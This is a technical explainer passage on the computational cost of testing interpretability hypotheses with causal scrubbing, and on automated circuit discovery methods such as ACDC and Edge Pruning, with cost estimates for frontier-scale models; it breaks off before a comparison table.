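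The larger counts are for strings of 40 parentheses. The increase from 4 to 10 comes from treeification. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 both use the output of head 0.0, so the program visits head 0.0 twice and draws a separate string each time. It also makes separate draws for the first token and for the unimportant parts of what these heads receive. The jump to 45 comes from token positions. Because the hypothesis claims that head 2.1 uses a separate result from each position, the program may draw a separate string for each one. Ignoring positions and the MLP layers, only 3^3 = 27 paths run through the model's six heads.

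More specific claims usually lowered the score, and for head 2.1 this was because the test made so many draws. The head signals that a string is unbalanced if it finds a problem at any position. The researchers' description of each position was slightly wrong, so some of the replacement activations contained a false alarm. An error that is small at one position can ruin the result when the test repeats it at 40. If each draw had a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 40 independent draws would be 55%. In the actual test, the scrubbed model was heavily biased towards answering "unbalanced", with a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings.

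The better formula accounted for head 0.0 also paying some attention to earlier parentheses, and it raised the score from 77% to 84%. The losses for the two halves of the refined explanation, 0.53 for the count heads and 0.68 for head 2.1, then roughly added up to the combined hypothesis's loss of 1.22.

The claim about head 0.0 recovered 88%, but when the researchers replaced that head's output with one from a random string, the score was still 84%, so most of the 88% doesn't depend on the claim. The final 72% also sounds better than it is. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, while a model that ignored its input and always gave the true proportion of balanced strings, about 26%, would have a loss of 0.57. One author pointed this out after publication. He still considered the explanation meaningful, because a scrubbed model remains as confident as the original and is penalized heavily for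 confident mistakes. He expected it to beat the constant guess easily after its confidence was recalibrated, but gave no measurement. A commenter replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without much more justification.

The researchers used 2,000 scrubbed outputs per hypothesis. Each output needed about 50 strings, so the final test processed roughly 100,000 strings, as many as one pass over the whole dataset. The standard error of the final loss was 0.07. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 0.01 would take 49 times as many outputs, or 98,000. A three-layer model is small enough to make even that feasible.

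### What caching can save

A program doesn't need to repeat work that depends on only one input. It can run the model once on each of the 100,000 strings, store all the activations, and then look up the activation of an unimportant parent instead of running another forward pass. Even without stored activations, one forward pass on the random input gives the activations of all of a node's unimportant parents.

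The program can't use stored activations for a node whose parents have been scrubbed. In the four-node graph, each copy of B receives a single input, so its value is an ordinary activation and can come from the store. C combines B's value on one input with another input, and D combines two results from different inputs. The program must compute both anew for each sample because the same combination will rarely recur.

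For the dense hypothesis about GPT-2 small, this limits the savings considerably. Heads in the first layer receive only the input, so all their activations can come from the store. They account for 12 out of every 13 visits to heads, so caching reduces the total from about 23 trillion to 13^11, or 1.8 trillion. This is about the same reduction as removing one layer from the model.

Another possible way to save compute is to expand only a small random part of the tree and leave the rest unscrubbed. This would avoid the exponential growth, but it is unclear whether the test would still catch the errors that the full tree exposes.

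### Finding inputs that match

Step 4 of the algorithm adds its own computation because the program has to find an input that gives the right value for a node of I. The simplest method is rejection sampling, where the program draws inputs at random until one gives the same value as the reference. If a share p of the dataset has the required value, this takes 1/p draws on average. A node that requires a property found in 1% of inputs takes about 100 draws, and a node that requires two such properties takes about 10,000 if they occur independently.

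Averaged over all reference inputs, the expected number of draws equals the number of different values the node can take. A value with frequency p is the target in a share p of cases and then takes an average of 1/p draws, so each value contributes one draw to the overall average. That makes two draws if A encodes whether a digit exceeds 3, and ten if it encodes the exact digit. The same average applies at every depth of the recursion because each input the algorithm draws, taken by itself, follows the same distribution as the dataset, as Redwood Research proves.

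These draws take much less compute than forward passes. The program checks for a match by evaluating the interpretation, which is usually a few lines of code, rather than the model. With a fixed dataset, it can evaluate every node of I on every input once, group the inputs by value, and then draw directly from the right group. Rejection sampling matters more when a program generates new inputs as it runs, because there is no finished list to group. Either way, every visit to an important node needs its own match, so a hypothesis with many paths also multiplies the number of draws.

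A very precise claim, like the one about names at fixed positions in web text, may have no match except the reference input itself. In a dataset of 100,000 inputs, rejection sampling would take 100,000 draws on average to find that input again. The search is slowest in these cases, yet the swap tests nothing because it replaces the input with itself.

### Replacing several activations without a tree

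The number of forward passes grows exponentially because of treeification, not because the test replaces many activations at once. Replacing many at once is still worthwhile in a test that needs fewer passes, because plainly false explanations can pass tests that replace one activation at a time.

A network might have five identical parts that each compute whether a number lies between 5 and 10, with their majority vote as the output. A false explanation says that two parts check whether the number is at least 5, two check whether it is at most 10, and only the fifth checks both. It also says that the output is True when at least four parts vote True. If a researcher replaces one part's value with its value on another number, the other four parts still decide the vote, so the output doesn't change. The false explanation also predicts no change, whichever part the researcher chooses, so it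 passes every test that replaces a single part.

Causal scrubbing replaces all five parts together. Suppose the dataset contains the numbers 1, 7 and 18, equally often. The real network returns True only for 7, a third of the time. When the reference number is 7, the replacements for the first two parts may come from 7 or 18, and those for the next two from 1 or 7. Each of these four parts outputs True half the time, while the fifth always does. The vote comes out True if at least two of the four do, which happens in 11 of 16 cases. For 1 and 18, the output stays False. The scrubbed network therefore returns True in 11/48 of cases, or 23%, instead of 33%, so the false explanation fails the test. No node in this example feeds more than one other, so the test takes no more compute than one forward pass per sample plus the passes that supply the replacements.

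Interchange interventions work in this way on larger graphs too. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines them as fixing some of a model's variables at the values they would have under other inputs. This is the same operation as a resampling ablation, but researchers can also use it to test predictions that causal scrubbing never tests. In the three-digit example, D should be True for the input (5, 1, 0) because of the first digit. Suppose a researcher replaces A's activation with the one from (2, 0, 9), whose first digit is too small. The same change in the interpretation turns its output to False, and the researcher checks whether the model's output changes too. Causal scrubbing would not make this swap, because the swap changes values in the interpretation.

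Each intervention of this kind requires one modified run, plus one run for every input that supplies a replacement. The time grows linearly with the size of the graph, but the number of possible interventions grows exponentially, since any subset of the nodes might be replaced and each replacement can come from many inputs. Researchers can test only a sample of them, and it is not certain how much a modest sample misses.

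Geiger and colleagues define a middle option, recursive interchange interventions, in which a replacement may itself be the result of an earlier intervention. In the four-node graph, a researcher could run the model on input 3 with B fixed at its value on input 2, and store the resulting value of C. A second run could use this value of C together with B's value on input 1. The output then mixes three inputs, as in the tree, and this takes one additional run. Repeating this for every path would make the number of runs exponential again, but a researcher can do it for only a few paths.

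### Checking one step at a time

Locally consistent abstractions avoid the tree by checking each step of an explanation separately. Each node needs a map that translates the model's activations into values of the interpretation. For example, A's map might translate its activation into whether the first digit exceeds 3. To check D, a program translates D's activation, then translates the activations of A and B and uses the interpretation to compute D from them. D passes if the two results match. The total time is again linear in the size of the two graphs. However, the maps usually have to be trained, which takes extra computing time and can make a correct explanation fail if the training goes badly.

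The local test and causal scrubbing disagree in several cases. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same mechanism and averages their results. An explanation that mentions only one copy will often pass the local test, because each step it describes is correct. Causal scrubbing would scramble the other copy and detect the effect on the output. If a model's output never changes, however, causal scrubbing accepts any explanation of the intermediate steps, since no swap can affect the result. The local test also compares intermediate values, so it can reject a false explanation.

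The methods also treat small errors differently. Suppose a model simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is extremely sensitive to its starting position, and the explanation describes the same calculation with slightly less precise numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local test shows only a small error. In causal scrubbing and interchange interventions, the errors build up until the results disagree completely. The local test seems more useful here for a researcher who wants to know which calculation the model performs.

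### Does the tree make the test stricter?

Researchers disagree about what treeification contributes. One view is that it is the only thing that makes causal scrubbing stricter than these other tests. The tree gives components combinations of activations that cannot occur in a test on the original graph. That test takes less compute, but an explanation that fails only on those combinations will pass it.

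Others see the tree mainly as a way to express more precise hypotheses. With separate copies, a researcher can claim that a first-layer head matters to one particular second-layer head and to nothing else. A hypothesis about whole nodes would have to call the first-layer head either important or unimportant. On this view, treeification is one more way of rewriting the graph, like splitting an activation into two parts, and the usual division of a transformer into heads has no special status.

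Even people who favor free rewriting acknowledge that copying can lose useful structure. For example, a model might predict the readings of several sensors from a single internal representation of whether a diamond is still in its place. A researcher may want to rely on there being only one such representation, but treeification creates a separate copy for each sensor and lets the copies receive different inputs.

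The parenthesis study suggests that more mixing doesn't always make a test harder. At one stage, the researchers divided what head 2.1 receives at each position into four parts and drew a separate string for each part, using up to 160 strings for that head alone. The score rose from 77% to 84%, even though the hypothesis had become more specific. A false alarm at a position was often spread over several parts of the activation, and drawing the parts from different strings diluted it. The researchers did not accept the higher score as genuine. The adversary they proposed as a remedy for false hypotheses could make the parts come from the same string, which would require fewer draws and return the score to 77%.

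## What the test would cost on a frontier model

The computing time for a causal scrubbing study is the product of four numbers:

total operations = passes per scrubbed output × scrubbed outputs per test × operations per pass × number of tests

The hypothesis largely determines the number of passes per scrubbed output, and the model largely determines the operations per pass, but researchers choose how many scrubbed outputs to average. A thousand samples give a fairly stable average but can miss rare failures. If an explanation fails on one input in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including such an input.

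The number of tests grows because a first explanation is rarely good enough. The induction-head study tested six versions of its hypothesis in four ways each, for a total of 24 tests. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler method to test a similar explanation, and three revisions raised the explanation's score from 28.2% to 73.5%.

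### A sparse hypothesis and a dense one

Suppose a researcher tests a sparse hypothesis about a model with 70 billion parameters, all of which process every token, on texts of 100 tokens. One forward pass takes 2 × 70 billion × 100, or 1.4 × 10^13 operations. Each scrubbed output needs 51 passes: 50 for the inputs it mixes, about as many as in the final test of the parenthesis classifier, and one ordinary run for comparison. For 1,000 scrubbed outputs, that makes

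51 × 1,000 × 1.4 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^17 operations

A chip used to run large models might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. At that rate, the test on the 70-billion-parameter model would take half an hour of chip time. The parameters fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the researcher would have to spread the model over several chips, but the total chip time would be about the same. Repeating the test 24 times would take 12 hours. A single test on a model that uses a trillion parameters per token would take about seven hours.

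By contrast, a dense hypothesis that includes every head of GPT-2 small and every edge between heads has 23 trillion paths. With one full pass per path and 100 tokens per text, a single scrubbed output takes up to 6 × 10^23 operations, or 46 years on the same accelerator. DeepMind used about as many operations to train Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter model of 2022, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

A program that runs only the heads each path needs would reduce the total to the equivalent of 160 billion passes, or about four months. Looking up first-layer activations instead of recomputing them would reduce this to nine days. A thousand scrubbed outputs would then take 24 years on one accelerator, or about a day on 10,000 of them, which a large AI company could afford. However, giving the MLP layers their own nodes would multiply the number of paths by 4,096, and the same run on 10,000 accelerators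 would take roughly ten years.

Hypotheses between these extremes show where the test becomes infeasible. The table assumes one full pass per path or input, 100 tokens per text and a single accelerator:

| Model | Hypothesis | Passes per scrubbed output | Time for 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Sparse, 51 inputs | 51 | 3 seconds |
| 70 billion parameters | Sparse, 51 inputs | 51 | 30 minutes |
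| 70 billion parameters | 26 heads in four groups, each group feeding only the next | 1,764 | 17 hours |
| 70 billion parameters | 26 heads in different layers, each feeding all later ones | 67 million | 74 years |
| GPT-2 small | All 144 heads and all edges between them | 23 trillion | 46,000 years |

The figures for 26 heads leave out the random inputs for unimportant components, which would roughly double them.

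The sparse test takes 565 times as long on the larger model because that model has 565 times as many parameters, so model size alone increases the time linearly. Adding connections between heads can increase it exponentially. With the same 26 heads in the same model, the test takes 17 hours when the connections are sparse and 74 years when each head feeds all later ones.

Conmy and colleagues call causal scrubbing "impractical for somewhat complicated causal hypotheses" because of the number of paths. This is true of the two densest hypotheses in the table, but not of the sparse one or of the 26 heads in groups, which many people would call somewhat complicated.

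A simple patching sweep can take more computing time than a sparse causal scrubbing test. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, treating every head and MLP layer at every token position as a separate node. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so a 100-token prompt has 520,000 nodes. Patching each node once, for a single pair of prompts, would take ten times as many passes as the sparse test with 1,000 samples.

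Lieberum and colleagues avoided such a sweep. Because the final scores are a sum of component outputs, one ordinary pass per prompt was enough to calculate each component's direct contribution. They then patched only the 45 nodes with the largest contributions.

### Why explanations of larger models tend to be larger

The half-hour estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that testing a hypothesis about a 70-billion-parameter model takes no more inputs than testing one about a three-layer parenthesis classifier.

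Larger models have more components that could matter. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 and Chinchilla has 5,120. The cost of the test depends on how many components take part in a particular behavior, since nobody would propose a hypothesis that connected every head. For Chinchilla, such a hypothesis would have about 10^145 paths.

The 45 nodes in Chinchilla (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of all positive direct contributions to the correct answer letter. These nodes are only the end of the circuit, yet they outnumber the 26 heads in the whole name circuit of GPT-2 small. This comparison is weak evidence that circuits grow with the model, because the two tasks are different.

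Researchers can't always avoid the problem by studying a smaller model. On a standard test with four options per question, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, so the circuit for choosing the letter may not exist in the smaller model.

Long texts also make hypotheses larger if a claim covers every token position separately, as in the parenthesis study. Each scrubbed output for a 10,000-token text would then need about 10,000 passes, each over 10,000 tokens. Producing 1,000 outputs on the 70-billion-parameter model would take more than a year.

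Another reason is superposition, in which several features share the same neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as an ordinary model approximating a much larger network in which the features are separate and have few connections. An explanation in terms of single features has to describe this larger network.

Redwood Research shows how causal scrubbing would handle superposition in a toy model with one neuron and two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂. The model should compute a weighted sum of their squares, but it can only square a weighted sum:

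(cx₁ + dx₂)² = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂

The task requires the two squares, and the product x₁x₂ is interference. If both inputs are usually zero, the product rarely matters, so using the neuron for both helps the model. To test this explanation, the researcher rewrites the neuron as a sum of separate terms, matches the squares to parts of the interpretation, and replaces the interference term with its value on random other inputs. The average loss should stay roughly the same.

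This works only if the interference behaves like noise. If another part of the model compensates for the interference, the explanation has to include that compensation. The interference also has to be sampled as a whole, because parts sampled separately would partly average out.

In a real model, the researcher would copy a group of neurons once for every feature the group helps compute. Redwood Research concedes that the explanation generally has to be as large as the model would be if it were expanded until each part had a single meaning, and that it saw no way to avoid this.

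The number of paths in an explanation depends on how densely its features are connected as well as on its size, so a larger explanation doesn't necessarily have exponentially more paths. If a researcher traces a behavior back through five levels of features, there are 243 paths when each feature depends on three earlier ones and about 24 million when each depends on 30. Superposition therefore adds the most compute to the test when the features are still densely connected after they have been separated.

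Gao and colleagues trained models in which most weights are zero to get sparse connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For 20 simple Python tasks, they found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right type of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. These results suggest that much of an explanation's size comes from how a model arranges its features rather than from the task.

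Training sparse models doesn't yet help with frontier models. Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. They also tried training a sparse model to mimic an existing dense one, but the results are preliminary.

### Memory, software and access

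Storing activations saves less time for a large model than for a small one. If each of 80 layers produces 8,192 numbers per token from its heads and another 8,192 from its MLP, at two bytes per number, the activations for a 100-token text take up about 260 megabytes. Storing activations for the 51 inputs for one scrubbed output takes 13 gigabytes, which is manageable, but storing them for all 51,000 inputs of the test takes 13 terabytes. The accelerator can recompute a text's activations in 0.035 seconds, so reading them back saves time only if the storage delivers more than 7 gigabytes a second.

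Standard inference software is fast partly because all the heads in a layer receive the same residual stream, so the software can process them together in large matrix multiplications. In a scrubbed run, each head may receive a different mix of inputs, so the program has to construct each mix and process the heads separately or in small groups. Software built for speed also usually doesn't expose the intermediate values a researcher needs to change a single edge. If a custom program took ten times as long, the sparse test would take five hours instead of half an hour, which is still feasible.

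Causal scrubbing also requires reading and overwriting the model's activations, which a text-only interface doesn't allow. If a company keeps its model's weights private, outside researchers can't run the test unless the company gives them special access. Chinchilla is Google DeepMind's own model, and the researchers who studied it all worked there. Anyone with enough hardware can test a model whose weights are public.

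### The largest models tested so far

No published study appears to apply the complete causal scrubbing algorithm to a model larger than GPT-2 small. Even for GPT-2 small, the evidence is mainly Shlegeris's brief remark about the explanation of the name task.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran path patching, a special case of causal scrubbing, on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A path patching hypothesis specifies which paths from input to output matter, but not what information they carry. Those paths all receive the original input, and all other paths receive a single replacement input. Causal scrubbing allows any number of replacement inputs, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out.

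Using only two inputs saves a lot of work, because the program can look up more of the activations instead of recomputing them.

The experiment on GPT-2 XL used prompts such as "The organization estimates that 42-", which the model tends to continue with a larger number. For each of the 1,200 heads, the researchers replaced everything that passed through the head with its value from a prompt with a different number, then measured the change in the model's predictions. With 100 pairs of prompts per head, this takes about 120,000 modified runs. Since the prompts have about six tokens, an accelerator at the speed assumed above could do the arithmetic in about five seconds.

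In GPT-2 small, eight of the 144 heads were enough to recover 98% of the effect. These experiments show which heads use the number but not what they compute from it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe writing hypotheses as labor-intensive and leave open whether path patching scales to the largest models.

The Chinchilla study used a model almost 50 times larger. After patching the 45 nodes one at a time, Lieberum and colleagues patched them all together, using activations from a question with a different correct answer. This recovered almost all of the model's performance on that second question. The experiment tests many components at once by resampling, but its hypothesis is only that these nodes matter, so it permits far fewer swaps than a full causal scrubbing hypothesis would.

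Lieberum and colleagues also concluded that some of the heads partly encode a position in a list, such as "third item". This explanation worked well for the usual labels A to D, but only partly when they replaced the labels with random letters. Finding an explanation that held up was apparently harder than running experiments on a model of this size.

### What worst-case hardness implies

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

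Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many circuit-search problems are NP-hard. They studied multi-layer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a separate component. One problem is to find a circuit of limited size that, with all other neurons removed, gives the same output as the full network on a particular input. This is NP-hard even for shallow networks, and finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size is also hard. They found similar results for a version based on activation patching.

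These results concern finding a circuit rather than testing one. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes only a run of the circuit and a run of the full network. The exponential growth in causal scrubbing comes instead from the many paths in the tree.

There is probably no fast way to check that a circuit matches the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a limited-size circuit that always matches is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If such a circuit could be checked quickly, the problem would be in NP, and complexity theorists think Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than that. Causal scrubbing samples inputs from a dataset instead, so it produces an estimate rather than a guarantee.

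NP-hardness also doesn't mean every case is slow. The proofs cover all possible networks, including ones constructed to be difficult, and training might produce easier ones. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible in principle but say the empirical evidence so far is against it. They also note that researchers can translate some of the problems they study into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well despite its NP-hardness. Many of the proofs require the circuit's output to match the network's exactly, and the paper leaves open whether accepting an approximate match would make the search easier.

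Other problems become manageable if the researcher accepts a weaker result. A polynomial-time algorithm can find a circuit that reproduces the network's output on a given input and includes at least one neuron whose removal would break the circuit, although other neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC does well at this easier task, which would explain why it finds useful circuits but often not the smallest ones.

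Checking whether a behavior survives removing any subset of a chosen set of neurons is hard in general, but the exponential part of the work depends only on the size of the set. A set of ten neurons has 1,024 subsets, and a program can try them all even in a very large network. Similarly, the exponential part of the work in causal scrubbing depends only on the size of the hypothesis.

Redwood Research considered whether causal scrubbing could work like a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Redwood concluded that it could not, because a new detail can always overturn an explanation that seemed sound. It also wrote, without offering a proof, that rejecting every false explanation is "probably NP-hard".

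If the guess is right, any test that always finishes in polynomial time will accept some false explanations. But causal scrubbing can take exponential time and still accept false explanations, for example when errors cancel out.

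## Automated circuit discovery

Causal scrubbing needs a written hypothesis before it can start, but ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) produces a circuit without one. Conmy and colleagues noticed that earlier circuit studies had followed the same routine: choose a behavior, represent the model as a graph, then patch edges one at a time and discard those that make little difference. ACDC automates the patching step.

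### How ACDC removes edges

The researcher chooses a graph, a set of clean prompts with a corrupted version of each, a metric and a threshold τ. The usual metric is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability that the remaining circuit gives to it, and the sum covers all tokens. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the full model gives "John" 90% and "Mary" 10%, a circuit that gives them 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.037, and one that gives them 70% and 30% has 0.116.

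The algorithm works backward through the graph:

1. It runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores all the activations, then runs it on the clean prompts and stores the output distributions.
2. It starts with the complete graph, at the output node.
3. It takes one edge into this node, replaces what the edge carries with the corrupted activation, and measures the KL divergence from the full model.
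4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, it removes the edge for good, so that the edge carries the corrupted activation in every later run. Otherwise it restores the edge.
5. After testing all the edges into the node, it moves to the next node back, and continues until it reaches the input.

A node that has lost all its outgoing edges can no longer affect the output, so ACDC can drop its incoming edges without testing them. In their main run on the name task, Conmy and colleagues set τ to 0.0575. With that setting, ACDC would remove the first edge tested if it produced the 80/20 split above, but keep it if it produced the 70/30 split.

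Step 4 compares each new circuit with the previous one rather than with the full model, so small losses add up. With a threshold of 0.01, the algorithm could accept 200 removals that each raise the divergence by 0.005, leaving a final circuit with a divergence of 1.

### ACDC as a restricted form of causal scrubbing

Conmy and colleagues explain in an appendix that causal scrubbing inspired ACDC. Each step of ACDC is a causal scrubbing test of the very simple hypothesis that only the remaining edges matter. ACDC accepts the removal of an edge if the smaller hypothesis does almost as well as the previous one.

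ACDC keeps the full value of every important node, as do most hypotheses in the induction-head study, so researchers don't have to specify what each node's activation means. ACDC also takes all its replacements from a single corrupted prompt, while causal scrubbing draws new random inputs as it moves through the graph.

These restrictions remove the branching. Thousands of paths may still lead from a head to the output, but they would all use the same pair of prompts and give the head the same activation, so it only needs to be computed once. Testing a circuit therefore takes one forward pass per prompt, whether it has 100 edges or 10,000. The total computing time depends instead on the number of hypotheses, because ACDC tests a new one for nearly every edge in the model.

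### Passes and running times

Testing each of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small once on each of 50 prompts takes about 1.6 million forward passes. If the prompts are 16 tokens long, an accelerator at the speed assumed earlier could do this arithmetic in about 16 seconds.

Conmy and colleagues finished their main run on the name task in eight minutes on an Nvidia A100, but only because they treated each head as a single node. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues needed 5.2 hours with 200 prompts and 11.3 hours with 400, on a faster H100 (*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, 2024).

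One likely reason is that the tests have to run in sequence. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) gives a cost formula in which each test uses the circuit left by the earlier removals. A program can process many prompts at once, but it has to decide whether to remove one edge before it can test the next, and a few hundred short prompts are too few to use a modern chip's full capacity.

Larger models need more passes because they have more edges, and each pass takes more compute. GPT-2 Large has about 811,000 edges, 25 times as many as GPT-2 small by the same count, and each pass takes six times as much compute. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that finding a circuit for a single prompt in this model took about five hours on an A100. A model the size of Chinchilla has about 40 million edges, so ACDC would need two billion passes for 50 prompts of 100 tokens. That would take 2.2 years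 on one accelerator even at full speed, compared with half an hour for the sparse causal scrubbing test.

### Results on circuits that people had already found

ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Other researchers had already worked out a circuit for this task by hand, and Conmy and colleagues' version of it has 262 edges. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in that circuit, so it found about a quarter of the circuit's edges. Those 68 edges covered all five types of component in the circuit.

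On the name task, the main run kept nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit of Wang, Variengien and colleagues. They belong to three of that circuit's groups and are enough to complete the sentences.

Both results come from a single threshold. To compare methods more fairly, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold. For each resulting circuit, they recorded the share of hand-found edges it included and the share of all other edges it wrongly included. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 1 if the method separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

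They compared ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted to use corrupted activations:

- Subnetwork probing learns a mask, a number between 0 and 1, for each component by gradient descent. At 1 the component passes on its normal activation, at 0 the corrupted one, and in between a mixture. Training rewards an output close to the full model's and penalizes every component it keeps. At the end, the program rounds the masks to 0 or 1.
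- Head importance scores rank the components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, and the researcher keeps the highest-ranked ones.

| Task | Metric | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Names | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | Task-specific | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
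| Greater-Than | Task-specific | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Names | Task-specific | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

In the docstring task, a four-layer model must predict the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The task-specific metrics compare the scores or probabilities of right and wrong answers.

ACDC did best on all three tasks with the KL divergence, but on only one with the task-specific metrics. The run that found the 68 edges used the task-specific metric. With that metric, ACDC scored 0.461 on Greater-Than across all thresholds, which is worse than guessing. The score may be low partly because the researchers assumed the worst case when they filled the gaps between thresholds. Even so, the clean result depended on a well-chosen threshold, and someone studying a new behavior has no hand-made circuit to help choose one.

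Conmy and colleagues also checked whether the methods find circuits that don't exist. They shuffled weights inside a two-layer model to destroy its ability to continue repeated text, then looked for a circuit that reproduced the original model's outputs. ACDC couldn't find a good one. The other two methods did somewhat better when they replaced activations with zeros, which is a bad sign because the shuffled model had no such circuit to find.

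A separate group used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small chooses "he" or "she" in sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", a behavior nobody had explained before. In the resulting circuit, information about the name passed through an MLP at the word "is". The group then confirmed from ordinary runs that the relevant heads attend to the positions expected from the circuit.

### Hand-made circuits as a standard

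The AUC scores are calculated on the assumption that the hand-made circuits are correct, which Conmy and colleagues doubted. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had mostly described groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues made a list of edges by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next. This gave 1,041 edges, many of which may not matter.

The docstring circuit is a worse standard because it fails at the task it is supposed to explain. The full model scores the right variable name 0.48 logits above the wrong ones on average, but this hand-made circuit of 37 edges scores it 1.6 logits below them. ACDC found a similar circuit of 34 edges that scores the right name 1.7 logits below. Matching the hand-made circuit raises ACDC's AUC, although both circuits fail. With the logit difference as the metric, ACDC found a circuit of 98 edges that scores the right name 0.32 logits above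 the wrong ones, much closer to the full model.

Two tiny transformers provide a more reliable standard because a compiler built them from known programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. When it used corrupted activations instead, its AUC dropped to 0.679 on one and 0.200 on the other.

Later studies rely less on overlap with known circuits. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov showed in 2024 that a circuit can share 90% of its nodes with one found by hand and still have a faithfulness of only 51%, or even 0%. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness as well as the AUC in *PAHQ* (2025).

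### Settings that change the result

ACDC tends to miss negative heads, such as those in the name task that counteract the heads copying the right name. If the metric is the logit difference, removing a negative head increases it, so ACDC removes the head at every threshold. Even with KL divergence, which penalizes any change in the output, ACDC kept the negative heads only at very low thresholds. At τ = 0.00398, the circuit had 443 edges and included many heads that nobody had linked to the task.

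One possible remedy is to keep every edge whose removal changes the metric in either direction, which is how Barez and colleagues describe ACDC. But when Conmy and colleagues tried such a rule on the name task, it recovered the known circuit less well than the original rule did with either metric. They also tried keeping the circuit's logit difference close to the full model's, but this was unstable. The circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, and whether ACDC kept an edge depended on whether it was above or below the full model's at that moment.

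ACDC never restores an edge it has removed, so its result also depends on the order in which it tests the edges. For the induction task, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they tested the heads of each layer in ascending order, though the reason is unclear. When two components can replace each other, ACDC keeps only one of them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) examines this problem in ACDC and in methods that use learned masks or gradient estimates.

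*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) tested a similar greedy search on a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. The search removed whole components, moving back and forth through the layers until a sweep changed nothing. It often ended with circuits that were larger than necessary, because an early removal made later ones impossible. Two of its circuits also failed on new data, while none from the paper's own method did.

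The corrupted prompts affect the result because a replacement can mislead later components as well as remove information. The divergence then rises even if the model hardly needed what the edge carried. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured this on the name task by replacing each component's output with the constant that harmed the model's performance least. For the median component, this constant did only 18% as much damage as an activation from a random prompt, but 89% as much as one from a matched prompt with different names. Matched prompts thus avoid most of the problem, but someone has to design them for each task, and Li and Janson argue that this may be impossible for some tasks.

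### Learning all the edges together

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, avoids testing edges one by one. Like subnetwork probing, it learns masks by gradient descent, but it learns one for each edge. The model's own weights stay fixed. Each component i receives

input to i = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

where yⱼ is the output of an earlier component j in the current run, ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and zⱼᵢ is the mask for the edge between them. At zⱼᵢ = 1 the edge is intact, and at 0 it carries only the corrupted activation.

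Training minimizes the circuit's KL divergence from the full model, plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges toward a target. The target rises gradually, so the circuit starts as the full model and shrinks. Random noise and a cutoff at both ends allow masks to reach exactly 0 or 1, and a final threshold rounds the rest. Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to produce very small circuits with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node that can remove all its outgoing edges at once.

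Because the edge masks adjust to one another during training, a removed edge can return at any point until training ends. The number of training steps doesn't depend on the number of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues used 3,000 steps of about 32 prompts each. If every prompt needs one corrupted pass, one masked pass and one backward pass, and a backward pass counts as two forward passes, training takes about as much compute as 384,000 forward passes. ACDC needs about 6.5 million forward passes for 200 prompts.

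They compared the methods on a harder version of the name task with 30 sentence templates, measuring the divergence on prompts that they had not used in the search. Each circuit kept about 3.4% of the edges in GPT-2 small:

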